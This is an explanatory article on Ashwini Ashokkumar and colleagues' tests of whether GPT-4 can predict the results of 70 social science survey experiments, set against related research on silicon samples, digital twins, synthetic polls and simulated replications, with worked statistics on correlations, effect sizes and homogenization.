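# Ashwini Ashokkumar's work on predicting social science experiments with language models, and the debate over simulated participants

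## How language models came to be used as survey participants

Ashwini Ashokkumar is a social psychologist who works on identity, politics and language. Her Harvard University profile lists surveys, experiments and computational text analysis among her methods. She was at New York University in August 2024, when Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues circulated the working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, and at Harvard when *Nature* published the finished study in July 2026. Both versions examine whether a large language model, a program that learns from a vast amount of text to continue the text it is given, can predict the results of experiments on people.

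Experiments on people take a lot of time and money, as Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology noted when the *Nature* study came out, so even a rough forecast would be useful. The idea of replacing participants with a model predates Ashokkumar's project and goes back to a handful of papers from 2022 and 2023. Most of them were about versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI has since retired.

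### Survey experiments and silicon samples

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to read different texts and compare their answers. Suppose 2,000 American adults read a short description of a proposed tax on sugary drinks and rate their support for it from 0 to 100. For a random half of them, the description includes an extra sentence saying that the money will pay for school meals. If average support is 47 without the sentence and 52 with it, the treatment effect, which is the difference between the two groups' averages, is 5 points. Because participants were assigned at random, the researchers can attribute the difference to the extra sentence, allowing for sampling error.

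To run the same study on a model, a researcher writes a persona prompt, an instruction describing the person the model should imitate, such as a 46-year-old Black woman with a college degree who votes Democratic. The researcher then adds one version of the text and the rating question, and the model returns a number. The model's answers for a few thousand such personas, mixed in the same proportions as the real population, are called a silicon sample. The predicted treatment effect is the average answer with the school-meals sentence minus the average without it.

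### Backstories from real voters

The term "silicon sample" comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*. They saw a use for the prejudices that language models absorb from their training text, which critics had often complained about. They argued that a model trained on the writing of all sorts of people holds many biases rather than one, and that the right opening text can bring out those of a particular group. They called this property algorithmic fidelity, meaning the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances inside a model mirror those in real groups of people.

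The statistical reasoning is short. Write V for a vote and B for a voter's background. The vote share that a model implies is the sum, over all backgrounds, of P(V|B) × P(B). Left to itself, GPT-3 has the wrong P(B), because the people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of voters. So Argyle and colleagues replaced it, taking backgrounds from real respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a large academic survey of the US public. Only P(V|B), how a person of a given background votes, then comes from the model, and everything hangs on whether that term is right. They proposed four criteria for judging it:

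- Readers cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
- Readers can infer the supposed speaker's background from the answer.
- The answer follows naturally from the background in form, tone and content.
- The links between attitudes, demographics and behaviour match the links in human data.

They set no numerical pass mark, and asked instead for repeated support across different data, measures and groups.

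Argyle and colleagues first tested GPT-3 against a survey in which Americans had listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. For each respondent, they gave GPT-3 a first-person backstory ("Politically, I am a strong Republican") and had it complete the list. They then hired 2,873 people to read lists from both sources. The readers judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be written by humans. They correctly guessed the writer's party for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

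To simulate votes, the researchers gave GPT-3 a backstory of up to ten facts about an ANES respondent, including race, age, party and church attendance. They then measured the probability that it would complete a sentence about voting with each candidate's name. The simulated Republican share was 39.1% in 2012, against 40.4% among the real respondents, and 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016. For the 2020 election, which took place after the training text ends, it was 47.2% against 41.2%. The correlation between simulated votes and the matching respondents' actual votes ranged from 0.90 to 0.94. Party identification probably explains much of this match. Among strong partisans, the two votes agreed 97% of the time in every election. Among pure independents, whose backstories named no party, they agreed 53% of the time in 2020, with a correlation of 0.02.

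In a last test, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to eleven survey questions and had it supply the twelfth. The strength of association between pairs of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the human figure by an average of −0.026, though a signed average lets errors in opposite directions cancel. The researchers, who had spent $29 on the word-list study, concluded that researchers of US politics could use silicon samples to try out question wordings and hypotheses before paying for human respondents.

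### From opinions to experiments

None of those tests contained a treatment. Horton (2023) did run experiments in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, using an approach drawn from economic theory. Economists routinely ask what *homo economicus*, an imaginary person who pursues goals rationally, would do in a situation, then compare the answer with what real people do. Horton proposed a second imaginary person, *homo silicus*, a language model that is given money, information and preferences in a prompt and then faces the same situation. He thought this could be informative because developers design these models to respond as a person would, and because the training text contains many examples of people working out what to buy, how to bargain and what wage to ask for.

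Horton based four simulations on earlier studies, for about $50 in all. In one, a hardware store raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm, which 82% of the original respondents had called unfair. He varied the new price and gave GPT-3 political personas from socialist to libertarian. The moderate and libertarian personas accepted $20, but none accepted $40. In another simulation, respondents divided a safety budget between cars and highways. None chose a 60–40 split under neutral wording, but it became the most common choice when the prompt presented it as the existing policy. The human study had found the same status quo bias. In a hiring scenario, a minimum wage shifted the simulated employer's choice towards more experienced applicants, as Horton's own field experiment had found with real employers.

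The results were less lifelike in dictator games, where one player chooses between two ways of dividing money with another. The most capable version of GPT-3 mostly made choices that fit its instructions when it was told to care only about fairness or only about its own payoff. Without such instructions, it chose the option with the largest total payoff, whereas real people had split between the two options. Older versions' choices hardly changed with the instructions.

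Since these are famous studies, GPT-3 might have been repeating what it had read. Horton asked it what percentage of people had chosen a given option in four of the dictator games. It answered 59, 57, 43 and 16; the true figures are 31, 78, 100 and 52. GPT-3 was therefore not simply reciting the numbers, but a model can learn the general finding of a study without memorizing its figures.

Horton considered the simulations closer to economic theory than to data collection, and he never offered them as evidence about people. He saw them as an inexpensive way to explore many variations of a study, find the interesting ones and then test those on humans. He also remarked that social scientists often care more about the direction of an effect than about precise levels, which lowers the standard of accuracy a simulation has to meet.

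The February 2026 revision, by Horton, Filippas and Manning, moves the GPT-3 results to an appendix as "woefully out-of-date" and reports new runs on later models. In the dictator games, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and DeepSeek without personas still chose quite differently from the human participants, even though the original study is almost certainly in their training text. All five models in the new budget experiment showed status quo bias, though GPT-4o showed much less than the others. The revised paper keeps Horton's original position that results from simulated agents need confirmation from human data.

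In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) called such exercises Turing experiments. In a Turing experiment, a machine has to reproduce the behaviour of a whole sample of participants, rather than pass for one person as in Alan Turing's imitation game. Ideally, the model has not seen data from the study in question, but Aher and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to enforce with models that other people trained. They varied the participants only by surname and title. They chose prompt wordings before looking at any outcome, by checking that the model gave usable answers, so that they could not adjust the prompts to produce the finding they wanted.

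Three of their four replications reproduced the human results with the largest model in the comparison. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split of $10 and the other can reject it and leave both with nothing, simulated players nearly always accepted half or more and rarely accepted a dollar or less, much as people do. The smaller models accepted at the same rate whatever the offer. In a simulation of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, 75 of 100 simulated participants kept giving electric shocks to the end, compared with 26 of 40 real ones. Simulated readers, like real ones, also had trouble with grammatical sentences that at first seem ungrammatical.

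The failure is more instructive, because the simulated participants gave perfect averages without the variation found between people. Groups of people guessing a quantity tend to be wrong individually and nearly right on average. Aher and colleagues put ten general-knowledge questions to text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3 that Horton used. Most simulated participants gave the exact answer to every question, including obscure ones such as the melting point of aluminium. Aher and colleagues called this a hyper-accuracy distortion and suspected that it came from the training that makes models more truthful.

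*Can AI language models replace human participants?*, a 2023 article by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, compared GPT-3.5's moral judgments with those of people. The model rated 464 scenarios, such as yelling at a server or saving someone from an oncoming car, on a scale from very immoral to very moral. Its ratings had a striking 0.95 correlation with average human ratings, although scenarios that differ so much are also easy to put in order, and Dillion and colleagues called the result "just one anecdote". They concluded that models will probably never fully replace participants but may help with developing ideas, piloting questions and checking results afterwards. Even this cautious conclusion drew a reply from Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), titled *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*.

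### Distributions, individuals and effects

These results concern different tasks, so they are not all evidence about a single ability to simulate people. A pollster wants the distribution of opinion, meaning the share of a population that gives each answer. Someone building a digital twin, a simulation of one person based on that person's earlier answers, wants to predict that person's next answer. An experimenter wants to predict the treatment effect. A model can do well at any one of these tasks and badly at the others, and the drinks tax shows why.

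Suppose the silicon sample's average support is 67 without the school-meals sentence and 72 with it. As a poll result, this is 20 points too high, but the predicted treatment effect is exactly right because an error common to both groups cancels out in the subtraction. The reverse can also happen. A model whose training text includes years of polling on drinks taxes might reproduce the 47 and the spread of answers around it, but then predict that a sentence no pollster has ever tested would raise support by 15 points, or not at all. Aher and colleagues expected experiments to be harder to simulate for a similar reason. The internet is full of evidence about which groups hold which political views, but what people do sometimes contradicts what they say. Something like the first pattern does occur in practice. Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, describes work by Nicole Meister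 at Stanford in which models gave a narrower range of answers than people do, along with the finding by Ashokkumar's team that GPT-4 predicted treatment effects well.

A model can match the distribution of a group's answers without matching the individuals in it. If half of a group supports a tax and the model assigns support to a random half, the distribution is exactly right, but each person's answer has only a 50% chance of being correct. Where a share p of the group says yes, assigning that share of yes answers at random agrees with the real answers p² + (1 − p)² of the time, which is 82% when p is 0.9. High agreement in a group where most people give the same answer is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict individuals. Argyle and colleagues wrote that fidelity does not imply an ability to simulate a specific individual. Later work scores distributions and individual answers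 separately, as *Simulating Public Opinion* does in its 2025 comparison of language models with an older machine-learning method. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that digital twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they are modeled on.

A model that predicts individual answers well may not predict treatment effects well. If people's ratings of the drinks tax have a standard deviation of 30 points, a 5-point treatment effect accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ratings. A model that ignored the school-meals sentence could therefore predict individual answers almost as well as one that used it, but its predicted treatment effect would be zero. A model can also be badly wrong about nearly everyone and still get the effect right, if its average error is the same in both groups.

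Settling Ashokkumar's question therefore required a large set of experiments with known human results, including some that could not have been in the model's training data. Hewitt and colleagues assembled 70. The vote shares in *Out of One, Many* would not have been enough, and neither would an accurate digital twin or a few replications of textbook classics, which any model's training data probably covers.

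## Testing GPT-4 against 70 survey experiments

### The archive and the prompts

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and their co-authors took 50 of their experiments from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a US programme that runs survey experiments for academics on a nationally representative panel. The other 20 were replication studies, which repeat earlier experiments on new participants. All 70 were preregistered, meaning the original researchers had recorded their plans before seeing any data. TESS accepts proposals before the results are known and releases the data whether or not a published article follows. Its archive therefore contains many experiments in which the treatment had little or no effect, and a forecaster who expects every treatment to work will do badly on it.

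An experiment with several texts or questions has more than one treatment effect, so the 70 experiments provided nearly 500 effects. The team also built a second archive, made up of megastudies, which each test many interventions against the same outcome. Both archives changed between the working paper and the final article.

| | Working paper, August 2024 | *Nature*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey experiments | 70 | 70 |
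| Treatment effects in the survey experiments | 476 | 469 |
| Participants in the survey experiments | 105,165 | 119,330 |
| Megastudies | 9 | 15 |
| Treatment effects in the megastudies | 346 | 606 |

The accuracy figures that follow are the working paper's, apart from those credited to *Nature* or to other researchers.

Each prompt to GPT-4 combined a persona, the text from one condition of the real experiment, and the survey question with its answer scale. The researchers averaged GPT-4's answers to many such prompts for each condition. Small changes in a prompt can shift a language model's answer, and averaging cancels much of that noise, as it does across participants in a human study.

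They then subtracted one condition's average from another's to get each predicted effect, and compared it with the actual effect. If GPT-4 predicted an effect of 8 points for the school-meals sentence and the actual effect was 5, that experiment would be one dot on a graph of predicted against actual effects. The correlation measures how closely the dots lie to a straight line.

### Accuracy compared with human forecasters

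Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the effects GPT-4 predicted and the effects the experiments measured. The measured effects contain sampling error, which no forecaster can predict, and adjusting for it raised the correlation to 0.91. The standard correction divides the raw correlation by the square root of the measurements' reliability, the share of their variation that is real. If the study used that formula, the reliability was about 0.87, so about 13% of the variation in the measured effects was sampling error. GPT-4's predictions left about 28% of that variation unexplained (1 − 0.85²), so sampling error accounts for nearly half of what they missed.

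The researchers also asked laypeople to forecast the results, because a high correlation would mean little if the results were obvious. Their average forecasts had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual effects. Miller mistakenly describes these laypeople as human experts. The researchers used expert forecasts only for the megastudies.

When the researchers averaged GPT-4's predictions with the laypeople's, the correlation with the actual results rose to 0.88, higher than either alone, so the two must have made partly different mistakes. If both sets of forecasts are first put on the same scale, the correlation of their average with the results is (r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2c), where r₁ and r₂ are the separate correlations with the results and c is the correlation between the two sets of forecasts. With separate correlations of 0.85 and 0.79 and a combined correlation of 0.88, c is about 0.74, which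 means GPT-4 and the laypeople largely agreed about which treatments would work.

In 2024, Ashokkumar and colleagues described GPT-4 as "equaling or surpassing" human forecasters. In the later *Nature* abstract, they claimed only that its accuracy was similar to that of pooled human forecasts. The later wording is the safer reading of GPT-4's 0.85 against the forecasters' 0.79, because effects from the same experiment share participants, texts and questions. The 476 effects therefore carry much less information than 476 separate experiments would. The comparison is also between two averages, since GPT-4's prediction is averaged over many prompts. The average of many people's guesses is usually more accurate than one person's, so the result doesn't show how well a single well-informed researcher would have done.

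### Could GPT-4 have remembered the results?

Some of the 70 experiments had appeared in journals before GPT-4's training cut-off, the date after which no text entered its training data, so it could have been trained on their results. Horton had checked for this problem by asking GPT-3 for the original percentages. Hewitt and colleagues instead divided their archive by publication date. If GPT-4 had relied on memorized results, its predictions should have been worse for studies that were still unpublished at the cut-off. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.90 for those studies and 0.74 for the published ones.

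This is good evidence against memorization as the main explanation, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 does better on experiments it has never read about. The two groups contain different experiments, and the same prediction errors produce a lower correlation in a group whose actual effects vary less.

An unpublished study may still have left traces online, for instance as a preprint or a conference abstract. The *Nature* version addresses most of this problem with a test on studies that were neither published nor publicly posted by the cut-off, and the correlation stayed high for them too. GPT-4's training data presumably still included descriptions of earlier experiments on similar questions. Using them is fair, since human experts forecast from the same kind of knowledge, but accuracy could fall on a topic that nobody has studied.

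Repeating the test on newer models is harder. Hewitt told Miller that their training data includes more recent studies and that some now search the web, so evaluators may need an archive of experiments that have never been online. Evaluators can also use a steady supply of new results. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) used papers whose findings first became public in 2026, after the cut-off dates of the models it tested.

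For the *Nature* version, the team also ran open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because their developers publish the trained parameters. Their correlations were also high, so the result is not peculiar to GPT-4. Open-weight models also make the work repeatable. Bickley points out that companies can change or retire proprietary models without notice, which leaves other researchers unable to check findings based on them. The team's public forecasting demo uses GPT-4o-mini to keep costs down, so the accuracy measured for GPT-4 may not apply to it.

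### Predictions in the right order but too large

If four treatments have actual effects of −2, 1, 3 and 6 points, and a forecaster predicts −4, 2, 6 and 12, the correlation is a perfect 1 because the predictions lie on a straight line when plotted against the results. But each prediction is twice the actual effect, and the typical error, measured as root mean squared error (RMSE), is 3.5 points. Multiplying all four predictions by 0.5 removes the error without changing the correlation.

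GPT-4 also overestimated effects, but less severely. Its predictions had an RMSE of 10.9 percentage points, which is large when a typical survey experiment moves answers by only a few points. Multiplying every prediction by 0.56, so that a predicted effect of 10 points became 5.6, cut the RMSE to 5.3. Bickley summarizes the *Nature* result as predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones.

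Part of this shrinkage would be right for any imperfect forecaster. The most extreme predictions tend to be extreme partly by mistake, so pulling them towards zero usually reduces the error. If predictions have a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects and vary exactly as much, the best multiplier is about 0.85. The multiplier of 0.56 is much lower, so GPT-4 did exaggerate the effects. One possible reason is that real participants skim, get distracted or forget the key sentence before they reach the question, while the model processes every word of the prompt.

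The exaggeration matters most to someone deciding how many participants to recruit. The sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a researcher who plans for a 10-point effect when the true effect is 5.6 points will recruit less than a third of the participants required.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, used the predictions released with the *Nature* article to compare GPT-4 with a forecaster who always predicts zero effect. For the 156 comparisons about which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis, the correlation was 0.81, but GPT-4's raw predictions had only 10% less squared error than predicting zero. Multiplying the predictions by a scaling factor increased the reduction to 66%. Shao et al. estimated the factor for each experiment from the other experiments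 only, so an experiment's own result could not improve its score. The correction should therefore work on new experiments that resemble the ones in the archive.

They also counted how often GPT-4's predictions passed an equivalence test against the human results. A prediction passes if the test shows that it differs from the actual effect by less than 0.20 standard deviations, which is 6 points if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 30. GPT-4's raw predictions passed on 58 of the 156 comparisons. A prediction of zero passed on 72, because so many of the actual effects were small. Zero also passed on 42 of the 58 comparisons where GPT-4 passed, so those 42 passes are weak evidence that the model had understood the treatment.

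The other 16 are more informative. A simulation that ignored the treatments but gave answers as noisy as GPT-4's would be expected to pass only 1.58 times where a prediction of zero fails. So GPT-4's predictions contain information about the treatments, but much of it becomes apparent only after correcting the size of the predictions, which raised the number of passes from 58 to 76.

Shao and colleagues give a similar warning about statistical significance. The human result was not significant in 93 of the 156 comparisons, so always predicting "no significant effect" would be right 60% of the time. GPT-4's raw predictions matched the human results on significance in 91 or 110 comparisons, depending on how the uncertainty of the predictions is calculated. The lower count is slightly worse than always predicting no significant effect.

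*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) reports that current frontier models, like GPT-4, overstate treatment effects when they simulate participants. Models that forecast an effect directly from a study's plan, without playing any participants, seem to do better. Vivalt found that each extra point of predicted effect was associated with 0.86 to 0.90 points of actual effect for the three newest models she tested. The contrast suggests that role-play may be part of the problem, although her trials are in economics, so the subject matter differs as well as the method.

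### How many participants is a prediction worth?

The corrected error is easier to judge as a number of participants. An experiment's sampling error shrinks with the square root of its sample size, so an experiment with a quarter of the participants has twice the error. If a typical study in the archive has a sampling error of 3.1 points and GPT-4's rescaled predictions have an error of 5.3, a human study as inaccurate as GPT-4 would have (3.1 / 5.3)² = 0.34, or about a third, of the usual sample. The experiments in the working paper averaged around 1,500 participants, so a GPT-4 prediction is roughly as accurate as an experiment on 500 people.

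The one-third figure is remarkable for such an inexpensive method, but GPT-4's error behaves differently from sampling error. Researchers can estimate the sampling error in a human study from its data, and doubling the number of participants reduces it by a known amount. Adding more personas mostly gives a more precise measurement of GPT-4's average prediction, which remains wrong if it was wrong to begin with. The one-third figure is also an average over the archive, so researchers can't use it to tell whether GPT-4 will be off by 1 point or by 12 in their next study. Hewitt told Miller that the field needs better ways to estimate the uncertainty of individual predictions, because otherwise people will trust some of them too much and others too little.

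### Megastudies

Megastudies compare many interventions with the same aim, such as twenty messages a health agency might use to encourage vaccination. GPT-4 predicted their results much less accurately than those of the 70 survey experiments. In the working paper's nine megastudies, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.47 for interventions tested in surveys and 0.27 for those tested in the field, where researchers measure what people go on to do. Some of the megastudies included expert forecasts, and on those GPT-4's correlation was 0.37 and the experts' was 0.25.

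The drop could have occurred even if GPT-4's predictions were no further from the truth. The 70 survey experiments covered many subjects and kinds of treatment, so their effects varied widely, and some were positive and others negative. With effects that varied, a forecaster gains a lot from getting the direction right and from knowing that a vivid argument moves people more than a slight change of wording. In a megastudy, every intervention is meant to move the same outcome in the same direction, and experts have usually designed them all, so the forecaster is left to rank interventions whose effects differ only slightly.

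For example, suppose a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points (the numbers here are invented). If the actual effects have a standard deviation of 8 points, the correlation between forecasts and effects is 8 / √(8² + 5²), or 0.85. If the effects have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the correlation is 2 / √(2² + 5²), or 0.37. The forecaster is just as accurate in both cases, but the correlation is lower in the second because the effects are more similar.

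Field experiments are hard to predict for other reasons too. It is easier to get people to say they intend to be vaccinated than to get them to a clinic, and whether they go depends on opening hours, transport and other things that no persona prompt mentions. Messages may also change behaviour outside a survey very little, which makes the differences between their effects even smaller.

Correlations of this size are still somewhat useful for choosing between interventions. If predictions and effects both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.37 means picking the better of two interventions about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The experts' correlation of 0.25 corresponds to 58%, and the 0.85 for the pooled survey experiments corresponds to 82%. GPT-4 can therefore help narrow a long list of interventions, but its first choice will often not be the most effective one.

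For the larger collection of 15 megastudies, the *Nature* abstract again reports lower correlations than for the survey experiments, and it describes them as comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. Like the claim about laypeople, this claim has changed from a possible lead over human forecasters to rough equality with them.

### Accuracy for different groups

GPT-4's training text does not represent all Americans equally, so the model could predict some groups' responses well and others' poorly. The researchers checked this by comparing predicted and actual effects within demographic groups, such as women. They also tested whether GPT-4 could predict interactions, which are differences in effects between groups, such as how much more a message moved women than men.

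GPT-4 could hardly predict interactions, meaning differences in a treatment's effect between groups. The raw correlations between predicted and actual differences were −0.01 for gender, 0.16 for ethnicity and −0.03 for party. On these figures, changing the persona from a Democrat to a Republican gave the researchers almost no information about how the treatment effect would change, even though GPT-3 had been able to predict votes from the party in a backstory alone.

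Interactions are hard to measure in people too. In an experiment with 1,000 participants in each condition, half of them women, and ratings with a standard deviation of 30 points, the overall treatment effect has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The difference between the effects on women and men has a standard error of about 2.7 points, twice as large, and that difference is usually smaller than the overall effect. Few of the effects in the archive differed by group, so GPT-4 had little to predict apart from sampling error. The adjusted correlations are much higher than the raw ones, but they depend on an estimate of how much the groups really differed, and there was little real difference on which to base that estimate.

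The archive contains few experiments in which groups respond in clearly different ways, which also weakens the test for bias. If a message has the same effect on Black and white participants, a model that ignores race will predict both effects equally well. Similar accuracy across groups therefore cannot show that GPT-4 can predict how groups differ. A convincing test would need many experiments in which they do.

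By the time of the *Nature* version, the authors also reported some differences in accuracy between groups. According to Bickley, these favoured white and Republican samples. Sample size could explain part of the difference by race. White participants are the majority in a representative US sample, so experiments measure the effects on them more precisely, which by itself raises the raw correlation. Republicans and Democrats are much closer in number, so sample size explains little of the difference by party.

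## What other kinds of test have found

### Opinion surveys

The 70 survey experiments tested whether GPT-4 could predict how a text changes people's answers. Polls measure what people already think, and Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, noted in 2026 that some companies now poll language models instead of the public. Pew has since compared this method with high-quality polls of real people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. GPT-4 did better on Republican samples in the *Nature* study, but that study measured treatment effects rather than levels of support.

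Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) also shows that the simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Both errors could occur if the model gives every persona the most common answer in its group. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy. All the simulated Democrats would then support it and none of the simulated Republicans would, so a gap of 20 points would become a gap of 100. If 60% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans support the policy, every simulated member of both parties would support it.

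In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas with demographic and political characteristics and asked how they felt about various social and political groups. They compared the answers with those of matching respondents in the American National Election Studies, the survey that Argyle and colleagues had used. The overall averages were very similar, but the averages for particular kinds of people were less reliable. The simulated answers also varied too little, so a pollster who treated them as real data would report too small a margin of error.

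Researchers call this lack of variation homogenization. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, found an extreme case in text-davinci-003. They ran 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments on new participants, about 1,000 times each. In six of the studies, the model gave the same answer to a central question in at least 99% of runs, so there was nothing to analyse. When a survey asked for a political orientation, the model chose the most conservative option in 99.6% of runs. In all 1,040 runs of another study, it preferred a kiss from a favourite movie star to $50. Park and colleagues named this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of taste and opinion as if they had a right answer.

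In the eight remaining studies, the model reproduced three of the Many Labs 2 results, and some of its effects were implausibly large. People tend to find a fairly expensive gift of a cheap kind more generous than a cheap gift of an expensive kind. The difference was 0.78 standard deviations among the Many Labs 2 participants and 9.25 in the model's answers. Part of the excess may arise because dividing by the standard deviation inflates an effect when the answers hardly vary. The main runs had no persona prompts and differed only through randomness in the model's choice of words, so the study can't show how much variety personas would restore.

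Personas and newer models have not solved the problem for pollsters. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested several methods popular in the industry. One system, THESEUS, came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating and within 1.8 points on voting intentions for Congress, but it missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Newer models, combinations of models and live news did not improve the answers, and some made them worse. Going from 500 to 5,000 simulated respondents reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, whereas a tenfold increase in a random sample of people would cut sampling error by about two thirds.

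Verasight, which published those experiments, sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. But the 14 races in its *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* had outcomes that no model could have learned in training. The synthetic polls missed the margin between the two main parties by 8.3 points (RMSE), compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Fourteen races are too few to say how much worse synthetic polls are in general, and the real polls were not very precise either.

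### Simulated individuals

Digital twins should reduce homogenization, since each twin starts from a different person's answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested them in 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. They made each twin by giving a language model one person's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Answering the questions took participants about 145 minutes. The researchers then invited the same people to new studies and compared each person's answers with their twin's.

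They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
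| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers score 0.629. Adding hundreds of answers to the demographic facts raised accuracy by only 0.002, a difference that could easily be chance. This also raised the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 means that the twins accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people.

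Joon Sung Park's team had earlier reported more encouraging results. They built twins from two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people and reported that the twins matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when retested. They also reported a much higher correlation than Peng and colleagues did, but calculated it across the questions each person answered. Such a correlation can be high even when a twin contains almost no information about the individual. Most people approve of honesty more than theft, for instance, so a model can usually put those two answers in the right order using only that general pattern. Peng and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same question, which removes that advantage.

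Peng and colleagues found five distortions in the twins' errors. The twins differed too little from one another, relied on demographic stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, showed ideological biases and behaved too rationally. The excessive rationality resembles the hyper-accuracy that Aher and colleagues found in GPT-3's general-knowledge answers. The error analysis was exploratory, so the list is better evidence of where to look for errors than of how common each one is.

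The news coverage of digital twins in September 2026 is evidently based on the same study, so it adds no independent evidence against twins. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* carries a press release with the same 164 outcomes and five distortions, and Gupta's article in *Science News* came out at about the same time.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples, works better than describing people in a prompt. Researchers fine-tuned an open-weight model on individual answers from a collection of 2.9 million, gathered in 210 past social science experiments. In experiments left out of the training, the model's simulated answers were 26% closer to the human distributions than before fine-tuning, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. The improvement was 71% when the model was trained on some conditions of an experiment and tested on the others. That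 approach would suit a researcher who has already tested two versions of a message on people and wants to predict the response to a third. But a better match to the distribution of answers doesn't guarantee a better estimate of the treatment effect, and the remaining error could still be large.

### Replications of published experiments

Cui and colleagues ran published experiments on language models and counted how many of the original findings reappeared. In 154 psychology experiments, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects, meaning the average effects of a treatment, but only 47% of the interactions, according to Panfilova, Bolshev and colleagues (2026), in *The AI interviewer*. A later version of the project covered 156 experiments from psychology and management. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) reports that this version reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects and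 46% to 63% of interactions.

*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) found a similar pattern in media research. Simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%), but only 6 of 22 interactions. Published interactions are more often false positives than published main effects are, so the model may have failed to reproduce some of them because the original finding was wrong.

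The success rates for main effects are less impressive than they look, because journals prefer to publish experiments that found an effect. A simulation that always produced a significant effect in the expected direction would score close to 100%. Simulations therefore also need to be tested on treatments that people did not respond to. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that, depending on the model, Cui and colleagues' simulations gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If a model produces false positives that often, a significant result from it is weak evidence that a treatment works.

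Low variation probably contributes to these false alarms. When simulated participants give nearly identical answers, even a trivial difference between two conditions is statistically significant, and adding more simulated participants makes this worse. Effect sizes are more informative, but the models predicted them only moderately well. Their correlation with the human effects was about 0.5, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4 in the 70 survey experiments, and the predicted effects were too large in both projects. The models could also have been trained on many of the published experiments, which makes the lower correlation more disappointing.

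### Field experiments and new results

Survey answers are a form of text, so language models might predict behavior less accurately than they predict survey answers. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, collected 276 field experiments from leading economics journals, on subjects such as job discrimination and household finance. They gave a GPT model the details of each experiment and three possible conclusions: the true one, its reverse and an unrelated variant, usually that there was no relationship. The model chose correctly 78% of the time across 1,261 conclusions.

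Random guessing would score 33%, but that is too easy a standard. Published field experiments usually report an effect, so someone who never chose "no relationship" might get close to 50% by guessing the direction. The test also ignores the size of an effect. Chen and colleagues deliberately removed numbers from the conclusions, so a job-training programme that raised incomes by 30% counted the same as one that raised them by 1%.

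When the researchers repeated the prompts, the model got 71% of the conclusions right nearly every time and 18% wrong nearly every time. Repeating a prompt to see whether the answer changes is therefore a poor way to detect mistakes. The model had particular trouble with experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, where researchers might most want advance warning of a surprising result.

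Vivalt tested newer models on the sizes of effects as well as their direction. In the November 2026 version of her test, the models forecast the results of economics studies, nearly all randomized trials, from the studies' plans. After screening, she had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Only papers released since May 2026 were a fair test of GPT-6 Astra, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 1.6 points on the drinks-tax scale if ratings have a standard deviation of 30.

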